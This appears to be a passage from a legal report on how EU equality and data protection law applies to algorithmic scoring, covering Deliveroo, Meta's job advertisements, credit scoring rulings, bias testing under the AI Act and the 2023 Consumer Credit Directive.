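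Three trade unions sued, arguing that the system penalised riders who went on strike. The Bologna court agreed that this was indirect discrimination. Deliveroo treated all absences alike, so someone who stayed away to strike, or because of illness or a sick child, lost as much as someone who did not feel like working. The court did not require statistics on how many riders had lost shifts, because the practice could put strikers at a disadvantage.

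Deliveroo's justification failed largely because the company already disregarded absences caused by an accident at work or a fault in the app. It could have adopted a less harmful alternative by also allowing for other good reasons, which required no new technology. The court ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision, although Deliveroo had by then stopped using the system.

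Outside Italy, the ruling's weak point is the protected ground. The court treated trade union activity as a form of personal belief, a reading that the Court of Justice ruled out for Directive 2000/78 two years later in *S.C.R.L.* A claim for riders with disabilities would be safer under EU law, as would a claim for parents who care for disabled children since *Bervidi*.

### Job advertisements on Facebook

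In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook to see who Facebook would show them to. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group specified only that the audience should be adults in the country concerned. Facebook's software selected which of these adults saw each advertisement, to reach people likely to click on it.

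In the Netherlands, women made up 97 per cent of the people who saw an advertisement for a receptionist, while men made up 96 per cent of those who saw one for a mechanic and 79 per cent of those who saw one for a chef, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Ekklesia reports that across six countries, including France, men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for mechanics' jobs and women 78.6 per cent of the audience for preschool teaching jobs.

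These are shares of an audience, so they should be compared with the shares of women and men among all Facebook users. If equal numbers of women and men used the site, a Dutch woman was about 32 times as likely as a man to see the receptionist's job. No realistic difference in user numbers could explain that. The 79 per cent for chefs is a ratio of less than four to one and would be easier to dispute.

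On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had discriminated indirectly on grounds of sex. It classified showing job advertisements as a service, so Meta was responsible for equal treatment even though other companies were offering the jobs. It also held that Meta had to monitor its system for stereotyping and counteract it, and that Meta had not shown it did this (Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*). A bank that never tests its model for disparities could face the same criticism.

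Meta told Global Witness that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This did not answer the complaint, because Global Witness had not tried to target its advertisements that way. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* notes Meta's acknowledgement that data on gender could form part of the algorithm. If those data significantly influenced who saw a job, the complainants arguably had a claim of direct discrimination, against which Meta could not have used the general defence of justification. That defence would have been difficult anyway, because Meta had already agreed in the United States to develop a system to reduce disparities in housing advertisements, which suggests that a less harmful method was feasible.

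The French Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in a decision of 10 October 2025. It recommended that Meta make job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options. The watchdog's *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) states that its decisions are not binding. Neither finding therefore settles how a court would weigh Meta's interest in showing people advertisements they are likely to click on.

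### The French family-benefits score

The French family-benefits fund, CNAF, has used a model since 2010 to help choose which households to check. About 32 million people live in households that receive payments from the fund. The model gives each household a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely. Factors that have raised the score include low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighbourhood and working while receiving the disabled adults' allowance.

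In October 2024, fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They rely on data protection and non-discrimination law. The case was still pending at the start of 2026.

Being singled out for checks more often is probably a disadvantage, because checks can be intrusive and lead to demands for repayment, although the fund can argue that a check is not a refusal of benefits. Discrimination is harder to challenge under EU law, because the equality directives protect benefit claimants mainly against ethnic discrimination, and Directive 79/7, on sex equality, leaves out most family benefits. The organisations therefore depend heavily on French law, which prohibits discrimination in social protection on many more grounds, including economic vulnerability.

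One input, the disabled adults' allowance, may not be neutral, because only disabled people receive it. Using it to raise a score could therefore be direct discrimination under French law. The Défenseur des droits similarly found direct discrimination on grounds of disability when a property manager rejected a prospective tenant whose income was a disability pension. The pension exceeded the required amount, but the firm's rent insurance did not count it as main income.

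For the remaining inputs, the fund's best argument is that the score finds overpayments more often than random checks would. But people with low and irregular incomes have to report changes often, and some benefits have complicated rules, so honest mistakes are likely to be more common among them. A model can predict those mistakes accurately and still concentrate investigations on the poorest households. The Conseil d'État could reasonably ask whether simpler forms, automatic use of income data the state already holds, or a larger share of random checks would recover about as much money.

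## How a rejected applicant can prove discrimination

When a bank's website rejects a loan application, the applicant may learn little more than the result. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that she cannot see why the system refused her or whether it refuses a disproportionate share of women. Under the equality directives, however, she has to produce some evidence before the bank has to produce any.

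### How the burden of proof shifts

In most civil cases, the person who makes an allegation has to prove it, but the equality directives divide this burden. The claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant then has to prove that there was none. National courts decide whether the claimant's facts are sufficient, and national law may allow any kind of evidence, including statistics. Member states need not divide the burden in proceedings where the court itself investigates the facts.

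A rejected applicant can sometimes rely on the defendant's own statements. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors said publicly that it could not employ immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The CJEU held that such statements could raise a presumption of discrimination, which the firm could rebut by showing that its actual hiring practice was different. The remarks about Roma customers in *CHEZ* had a similar role, but a refusal by a scoring model comes with no such remarks.

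Once the burden of proof has shifted, a bank facing a claim of direct discrimination has to show that the protected ground did not influence the score. It can do this, for example, by disclosing the inputs and rerunning the application with the applicant's sex changed. If the claim is of indirect discrimination, the bank can dispute the disadvantage or justify the practice.

The applicant's difficulty is getting the burden of proof to shift. Once it has, an opaque model is a problem for the defendant. Deliveroo did not explain to the Bologna court exactly how its system calculated riders' scores, and the court held this against the company because the burden had already shifted. A bank that buys a model from a supplier and cannot explain it could lose in the same way.

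### Danfoss and Meister

The CJEU held in *Danfoss* (1989) that an employer with an opaque pay system must prove that the system does not discriminate, once it is shown that women earn less than men on average. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements for mobility, training and length of service. A trade union sued on behalf of two women. It could show that men in their pay grades earned 6.85 per cent more on average, but the women could not find out why a man doing the same work earned more.

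According to the Czech government office's (Úřad vlády ČR) summary, *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, the CJEU held that an employer must prove its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and the claimant shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. Demanding more of her would have left her without effective legal protection.

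The CJEU then considered the criteria separately. Danfoss could reward adaptability to different hours and workplaces if this mattered for the job. It did not have to specially justify rewarding length of service, because experience usually improves performance. But in *Cadman*, the CJEU (2006) held that an employer must justify this criterion if a worker raises serious doubts about it. A court might similarly assume that length of credit history is relevant to lending until an applicant gives good reasons to doubt it.

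Galina Meister had much less evidence than the Danish union. She was born in Russia in 1961 and held an engineering degree that Germany recognised. Speech Design advertised twice for an experienced software developer and rejected her both times without an interview or explanation. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked the German courts to order the company to produce the file of the person it had hired.

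In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law gave Meister, a rejected applicant, no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, even if she plausibly met the requirements for the job. But a refusal to give any access to information could be one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design had not invited her to an interview even though it did not dispute her expertise. The Federal Labour Court dismissed her claim in 2013 because it found too little evidence to presume discrimination, even taking the company's silence into account.

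### Which case does a credit score resemble?

A black-box credit score resembles the pay system in *Danfoss*, but the rule in that case does not apply without average figures for a large group. A person rejected by the score is usually in Meister's position. She knows her own finances and the result but doesn't have those figures.

If she could get such figures, she would have a good argument for extending *Danfoss* to lending. The need for effective legal protection is not specific to pay, and the CJEU relied in that case on an earlier one about opaque recruitment. Publishing its criteria without their weights would not help a bank much, since knowing the names of the pay supplements did not tell the Danish women how Danfoss had applied them.

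However, the bank would have a better reply than Danfoss had, because the union compared people in the same pay grade, while loan applicants differ in income and debts. In a later case, *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), the CJEU referred to significant statistics that show an appreciable difference in pay between jobs of equal value. A bank could therefore argue that only the gap between applicants with similar incomes counts. But the applicant cannot adjust for variables she cannot see, which is another reason for a court to start from the unadjusted gap.

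Obtaining the figures is harder than arguing about them. Researchers or campaigners sometimes collect them from outside the organisation, as Global Witness did with Facebook's job advertisements. An equality body may help in some countries. Freedom of information laws can be used to request information from public authorities, but the requests don't always yield much. Xenidis reports that requests about the French family-benefits score produced the source code of former models, but not of the current one, and partly redacted lists of variables. A private bank normally has no duty to answer such a request.

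### The score as an automated decision

The GDPR lets the applicant demand information without first showing any sign of discrimination. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In OQ's case, the CJEU read this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

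A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

The CJEU treated SCHUFA's score as a decision partly to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. After the ruling, someone in OQ's position can ask the agency to explain the score.

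The CJEU also said that a national law authorising automated scoring must require measures to prevent discriminatory effects. It took this requirement from the GDPR's preamble, which lists ethnic origin, political opinion, religion, trade union membership, genetic or health status and sexual orientation. The list omits sex and age, so it is less useful to a woman who suspects that a model lowered her score because of her sex.

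These rights depend on how the lender uses the score. SCHUFA's score was decisive in practice, but a bank whose staff really weigh the score against other information may fall outside Article 22. The Dutch bank Bunq blocked a customer's accounts after its software flagged a transaction as suspicious. The District Court of The Hague rejected his request for an explanation because employees had taken every step after the initial alert. Some banks may therefore add a human reviewer to avoid Article 22, and an applicant will find it hard to show that the reviewer merely approves the model's output.

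### What the applicant can ask for

Where Article 22 applies, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. It told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

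The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and show her which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough. However, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

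From the scorecard described earlier, an applicant could learn that she lost 21 points for her one late payment and would have qualified without it. She can check whether she paid late and, if not, contest the score. But the scorecard's simplicity may be a disadvantage in court, where her expert would probably prefer the formula.

Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy, as SCHUFA had against OQ. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

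This ruling should make *Meister* more useful to people whom a model rejects. Speech Design had no duty to give Meister the file, so its silence proved little. A credit agency that refuses an explanation under Article 15 breaks the law, which gives a judge more reason to draw an adverse inference. The CJEU has not yet decided whether a breach of Article 15 can help to raise a presumption of discrimination, but *Meister* does not prevent a national court from taking such a breach into account.

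The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

### Why one explanation cannot show a disparity

An explanation can be good evidence of direct discrimination. If the agency admits that CK would have passed had she been a man, she needs hardly any other evidence. In her case, the Vienna court's expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data behind each factor, and gave date of birth, address and sex as examples. If sex did lower her score, she might have had a claim under the Austrian law that transposes Directive 2004/113, since a phone contract is a service. The proceedings before the CJEU concerned only her access to information.

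Indirect discrimination is different because it requires a comparison between groups. Suppose two banks each tell a woman that she would have qualified if she had worked full time. Each bank had 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. The first refused 300 women and 290 men, and the second refused 450 women and 250 men. Both explanations are correct, but only the second bank's figures suggest indirect discrimination.

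Applicants could try to pool their explanations. Two hundred refused women would learn a lot about which factors lower a score, but they wouldn't know how many men the bank had refused or how many women it had accepted. People who ask for explanations are also unlikely to be typical applicants.

A French dispute shows the same limit. Universities handle applications through the platform Parcoursup, and the Défenseur des droits had warned that ranking candidates partly by their secondary school could disadvantage those from poorer areas. A national students' union asked three universities for their algorithms. The Conseil d'État held that only individual candidates could obtain information, and only about the criteria and methods used to examine their own applications, after a decision had been made. The union therefore could not use such requests to compare candidates from different schools.

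The Vienna expert went further, proposing that the agency list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its explanation. If the list also gave each person's sex, it could reveal a disparity. The CJEU did not give CK a right to see other people's data, but it required the agency to give the authority or court any such data that her right of access covered.

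In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the CJEU had already accepted that a national court may require third parties' personal data to be disclosed to it so that it can weigh the interests involved. A bank therefore cannot defeat a discrimination claim merely by invoking its other customers' privacy. A judge could ask it for approval rates or for records without names. But national procedure largely determines whether the judge can do so before the applicant has raised a presumption of discrimination, and under *Meister* the applicant has no EU right to insist on it. The bank also may not know its customers' ethnic origin, and would then have no ready figures to disclose.

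### The digital omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to say that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) objects that the new wording moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The Commission also proposed letting companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection. This could matter more to a rejected applicant than the change to Article 22, because a bank might argue that she wants her data only to sue it. Under current law, her motive is irrelevant. In *FT* (2023), the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted it for a claim against his dentist.

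Neither change is law as of early December 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On 17 November, Turki still described the GDPR amendments as planned (netzpolitik.org, *Digitaler Omnibus*). Until the two institutions agree and the amendments take effect, applicants can rely on Articles 15 and 22 as the CJEU has interpreted them. *Digitaler Omnibus* notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

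### SyRI and GALOP II

Dutch courts have been stricter about opacity when the state used the model. The government's SyRI system linked data from different sources and produced reports on people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society organisations and two citizens challenged the legislation behind it. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because it lacked sufficient safeguards.

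The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", where more residents were poor or vulnerable. The court saw a risk that the system would make connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The court did not know the risk indicators or how the model worked, so it could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with this risk.

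The GALOP II project used a risk model to select addresses for checks on social assistance. A man who received home visits after his address was selected argued that the selection was discriminatory. The Dutch Administrative High Court followed the reasoning in the SyRI case and held that the visits were unlawful, because the selection method was not transparent and so nobody could refute his suspicion. He succeeded without any figures on whom the model selected, something Meister and the Danish union could not have expected to do.

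GALOP II is a better model for challenges to welfare systems such as the French family-benefits score than for claims against private banks. An authority that visits someone's home interferes with their private life and has to justify this from the start. A private bank generally has to justify a refusal only after the applicant has raised a presumption of discrimination, so a refused borrower cannot simply rely on the ruling. It may still help to persuade a civil judge that an unexplained model deserves suspicion.

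### Equality concerns in data protection cases

Courts in the EU often address equality concerns through data protection or privacy law. In the SyRI case, the court considered the risk of discrimination as part of its reasoning on private life. In OQ's case, the CJEU mentioned discriminatory effects only in general terms, to support its reading of Article 22 of the GDPR. In the Bunq case, neither the customer nor the court raised discrimination, although transaction monitoring can exclude innocent people of certain nationalities or ethnic groups from banking.

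Unlike a discrimination claimant, someone who relies on the GDPR does not need a protected ground or a comparison group, so even an applicant whom a model marks down for her brand of phone can ask for an explanation. The GDPR also requires companies to be able to show that they process data lawfully and fairly, while a discrimination claimant has to produce the initial evidence herself. Data protection authorities can investigate and impose large fines.

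Data protection law can also cover grounds, such as age, that the equality directives don't cover in lending. Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman objected to an upper age limit in Svea Ekonomi's credit assessments because age alone does not describe a person's solvency or willingness to pay.

But a lender can explain every score clearly, correct every error and still refuse one group far more often than another. A judgment about access to data does not establish or condemn that disparity, and it gives other members of the group little to rely on. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the data protection authority ruled on the use of nationality data, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found that the tax administration's selection criteria had indirectly discriminated against complainants because of their foreign origin.

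A rejected applicant could likewise ask for an explanation first and use it in a discrimination claim, but she may run out of time. CK won a final judgment against the credit agency in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years later. Many national deadlines for bringing a discrimination claim are much shorter.

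## Whether lenders may use protected data to test for bias

A bank can refuse one ethnic group far more often than another without noticing. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that indirect discrimination can stay hidden from the organisation as well as the victim. Xenidis therefore wants companies and authorities to test their systems before, during and after deployment. But a bank can compare approval rates between two groups only if it knows who belongs to each, and EU data protection law restricts the use of much of that information.

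### Which grounds the GDPR restricts

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories only partly match the grounds protected by the equality directives.

| Ground in the equality directives | Special-category data? |
|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Disability | Usually, as health data |
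| Sex | No |
| Age | No |

Conversely, political opinions, trade union membership, and genetic and biometric data are special categories of data, but the equality directives do not protect people on those grounds, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

Article 9 of the GDPR does not cover sex or age, so a lender can test for gaps between men and women, or between age groups, in approval rates for example, under the regulation's ordinary rules. The lender needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, and must not collect more data than the test requires. Lenders normally already know their customers' dates of birth.

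Data on ethnic origin is much harder to use lawfully. Article 9 of the GDPR allows it with explicit consent, but an applicant who needs a loan may fear that leaving the question blank will count against her, in which case her consent is not free. Another exception covers processing for a substantial public interest, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so a bank cannot rely on its own wish to be fair.

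In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing special-category data, because it can reveal sexual orientation. A bank that estimates customers' ethnic origin from their surnames, instead of asking customers for it, is therefore probably processing special-category data, even though a surname is ordinary personal data.

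### The AI Act's permission and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act of 2024 gave some companies the missing legal basis. Its Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, process special-category data to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) stresses that the exception applied "only in the high-risk regime". It also did not cover deployers, the companies that use a system, such as a bank that only used a model bought from a supplier.

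The EU has since rewritten this rule. The part of the digital omnibus that deals with AI, unlike the proposed changes to the GDPR, became law in July 2026. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deletes Article 10(5) and puts a new Article 4a in its place. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
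- The company limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

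Article 4a keeps the old conditions but extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. These organisations may use it only where the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

The move also changed when the permission applies. Article 10(5) was among the rules for high-risk systems, which the same amendment postponed to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 4a is in the Act's opening chapter and has applied since the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A preamble paragraph describes bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to the exception in the GDPR.

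In January 2026, according to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and that its scope be clearly limited. The omnibus keeps the strict-necessity requirement but barely limits the scope. EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards for special-category data. Since the conditions for processing have not changed, the added risk comes mainly from the number of organisations that may now hold such data.

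A company that collects sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment still breaches both the AI Act and the GDPR if it then uses the data for something else, according to *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024). The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also bars lenders from using special-category data in the credit assessment itself. A simple scorecard may not count as an AI system, and if it does not, a lender using it cannot rely on Article 4a.

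The extension to deployers and other systems also expressly creates no obligation to test. A bank's lawyers might advise against testing, because a claimant could use a documented disparity as evidence. That advice seems short-sighted, since a bank that has to prove its model was necessary will need tests of the alternatives. But a bank that doesn't expect to be sued may still prefer not to know whether its model produces disparities.

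### Ethnic data in France and Ireland

Article 4a is the same in every member state, but national rules and habits on ethnic data differ widely.

France is the strictest well-known case. In November 2007 its Constitutional Council struck down a provision on studies of diversity and discrimination. It held that such studies may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race, because the Constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion. French researchers mostly use the birthplace and nationality of people and their parents instead. The criminal code also sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for storing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin without express consent, except where the law allows it.

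Since 2006, Ireland's census has asked residents to choose an ethnic or cultural background, and Irish Traveller is one of the options. The results give an Irish bank's analysts official categories and local figures to compare their own with, but no information about a particular applicant.

A French lender could argue that Article 4a is one of the cases the law provides for, and that an EU regulation takes precedence over conflicting national law in any event. The argument looks sound, though a cautious compliance department might hesitate to be the first to rely on it. The French substitute, country of birth, is also legally weak because it does not establish ethnic origin by itself. Birthplace figures can therefore support a claim of ethnic discrimination but cannot prove it on their own. They also miss the French-born grandchildren of immigrants, whom a model may still disadvantage through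 their address.

### What happens when a model cannot see gender

The best-known argument for collecting more data comes from a study of sex, not ethnic origin. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated lending under three kinds of rule. The first lets lenders collect gender data and use them in the model, the second lets lenders collect the data but not use them as an input to individual decisions, and the third forbids both (Ovchinnikov, 2022, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*). The study's examples were Singapore, the EU and the United States, respectively.

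Researchers trained machine-learning and older statistical models on data about more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. They measured discrimination as the gap between men and women in positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender has held women to a higher standard.

INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that withholding gender made this gap nearly 2.8 times as large and cut profit by about 0.25 per cent. The 2.8 is a ratio, so the gap may have been small to begin with. Smith School of Business' *AI Bias* reports that, in one simulation, allowing the model to use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 per cent and left men's unchanged.

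In the article's example, a woman with three years of work experience is as reliable a borrower as a man with five, while a man with three years is too risky. Most past borrowers are men. A model without data on gender therefore learns mainly from men's records and rejects everyone with three years of experience, including the women who would have repaid.

An EU lender cannot adopt the obvious remedy, because using sex to set a score is direct discrimination. The study also tried methods that use gender only while building the model:

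- Rebalancing removes some men from the training data or adds weight to the women. This reduced discrimination, but some riskier men then got loans too.
- Gender-aware tuning uses gender to choose the model's general settings but not the weights of its variables. This also helped, at a small cost in profit.

Another method estimated each applicant's gender from other variables, with up to 91 per cent accuracy, and used the estimate in the lending decision. It cut discrimination by almost 70 per cent and raised profit by 0.15 per cent. In the EU it would very probably also be direct discrimination, because the lender would be scoring people by their presumed sex.

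### Later evidence

Newer work confirms the finding about women but shows that it does not extend to every group. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025). They compared the platform's annual return on loans to each group, which should have been similar if the platform priced risk correctly. They then built two models from the platform's variables, one with race and gender and one without.

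| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Change in approval rate if the model used race and gender |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points |
| Black | 7.7% | −3 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | +1 point |

The model without race and gender overestimated women's risk, as Kelley's study would suggest. But it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers, who would have lost loans and paid more interest if the platform had used race. This result is a problem for the argument that lenders should use protected data because it helps disadvantaged groups. The models with and without this data were almost equally accurate overall, so a bank that checked only accuracy would have missed both errors.

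The audit was limited because the platform withheld its actual risk score and the researchers had to rely on estimates of race and gender based largely on names. A comparison of returns also leaves out people whom the lender refused.

Other results are mixed. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), a model without protected data did better than the baseline on both profit and fairness, though every model lost money under the study's economic assumptions. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) found that models designed for fairness balance fairness and accuracy better than ordinary ones. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that gender information leaks into a model's logic in ways the usual fairness measures miss.

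A lender can't tell in advance which of these patterns its model will follow. This is a good argument for letting lenders collect protected data to test their models, but a much weaker one for letting them score people by sex or ethnic origin.

### The case against wider collection

A bank that records religion or ethnic origin for testing may be tempted to use the data for scoring too, much as the Dutch tax administration used second nationality. A leak would also expose people to harm well beyond lending. Article 4a's conditions are meant to address both risks, but an applicant cannot check whether the bank obeys them.

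Some applicants will not believe the bank's assurances. Members of groups that officials have registered and persecuted have particular reason to distrust a form that asks about origin. If they leave the question blank or abandon the application, the bank's figures will be least reliable for the people it most needs to know about.

Ethnic categories are also contestable, since people of mixed origin may fit several of the boxes on a form or none. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) object more broadly that fairness techniques based on demographic data often leave out questions of governance and politics. For example, a bank could equalise its approval rates across ethnic groups on a loan so expensive that nobody should take it out.

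These objections are stronger against a permanent register of every customer's origin than against an occasional test. CDT (2024), an American digital rights organisation, lists controls that would help, such as letting people decide whether to share their data and giving a separate team responsibility for oversight.

### Testing without a full set of data

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, could hold the sensitive data so that the bank never sees them. The bank would send its decisions to the office, which would match them with its own records and return only the approval rate for each group. The fourth condition of Article 4a stops a bank from passing special-category data to an outside auditor. This arrangement avoids that condition because the bank sends only its decisions. But the statistics office is neither a provider nor a deployer, so it would seem to need consent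 or a national law of its own rather than Article 4a.

Estimates are the usual American solution. The method in Coots's audit combines surname and place of residence. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and that 5 per cent of all members of B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is then

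(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 88 per cent.

The auditor counts the applicant as 0.88 of a member of group B when calculating that group's approval rate. This requires population figures by ethnic origin. An Irish lender can get some of these from the census, but a French lender cannot.

Errors in such estimates usually make a disparity look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, a bank approves 70 per cent of 8,000 applicants from group A and 48 per cent of 2,000 from group B. If the method wrongly assigns a fifth of B to A and a twentieth of A to B, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the measured rates are 68.9 and 52.4 per cent. The gap shrinks from 22 points to 16.5. Coots and colleagues also warn that the racial disparities they studied may be larger than they estimate. A large gap in estimated data is therefore fairly good evidence of a disparity, but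 a small gap does not rule out a large disparity.

Voluntary samples need even less data. A bank could ask some applicants about their origin after deciding on their loans, when the answer can no longer affect the decision and consent is easier to regard as freely given. With 400 answers from each group, a true gap of 22 percentage points would typically appear as between 15 and 29, which is clear enough to act on, but a gap of 8 points could appear as anything from 1 to 15. The sample may also be skewed, because people the bank has just refused may be less willing to reply. Still, where a sample would be enough, it is hard to see how asking every applicant could be "strictly necessary" under Article 4a.

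Researchers have also tried to test for bias without data on protected groups. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists methods that look for discrimination against groups a computer has identified by itself, and the Dutch audit tool works similarly. Such a tool might find that a model refuses unusually many applicants who rent in two districts and have recently changed jobs. Renters who change jobs are not a protected group, so someone still has to find out whether most of them share an ethnic origin.

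## The non-discrimination rule in the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive

A bank's lending model may refuse disabled applicants far more often than others with the same income. The equality directives protect disabled people only in employment, so they do not cover these refusals. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers them for most ordinary consumer loans, and member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026.

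### What Article 6 prohibits

Article 6 of the *Directive on credit agreements for consumers and repealing Directive 2008/48/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023) requires member states to ensure that lending conditions do not discriminate against consumers "legally resident in the Union" because of their nationality, place of residence or "any ground as referred to in Article 21" of the Charter. Its second paragraph permits different conditions of access to credit if they are "duly justified by objective criteria".

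The EU had already used much the same wording for bank accounts. Article 15 of the 2014 Payment Accounts Directive forbids banks to discriminate on these grounds when a consumer applies for or uses a payment account. It has no exception for objective criteria, presumably because a bank risks little by opening an account without an overdraft, while a lender has to distinguish between applicants by how likely they are to repay.

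The 2023 directive does not define "legally resident", but the 2014 directive defines it to include asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. A court would probably interpret the term the same way in the 2023 directive. Someone with no right to stay in the EU cannot use Article 6, but can still rely on the national law that transposes Directive 2000/43 if a lender discriminates on grounds of ethnic origin.

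It is less clear whether Article 6 covers the price of a loan. The article concerns "the conditions to be fulfilled for being granted a credit", such as a minimum income or score, and a borrower who pays 12 per cent interest instead of 8 has still been granted credit. But Article 6 also protects consumers who already "hold" a credit agreement and have no more conditions to fulfil. The preamble's statement against discrimination likewise covers consumers who request, conclude or hold credit, and does not mention conditions. A lender that accepts everyone but charges older people more would therefore probably have to justify the difference.

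### What Article 6 adds, ground by ground

Article 6 covers every ground in the table. The last column shows which data Article 18 of the directive excludes from credit assessments because they are special-category data.

| Ground | Equality directive that covers lending | Does Article 18 bar the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2004/113 | No |
| Ethnic origin | 2000/43 | Yes |
| Age | None | No |
| Disability | None | Usually, as health data |
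| Religion, sexual orientation, political opinion | None | Yes |
| Language | None | No |
| Property | None | No |
| Nationality, place of residence | None | No |

Age is probably the most important addition. An EU rule now protects the 58-year-old whose bank marks down her loan application because of her age. The bank can still consider that her income will fall if she retires before the loan ends, because that is a fact about her finances, but it needs a separate justification to deduct points for her age itself.

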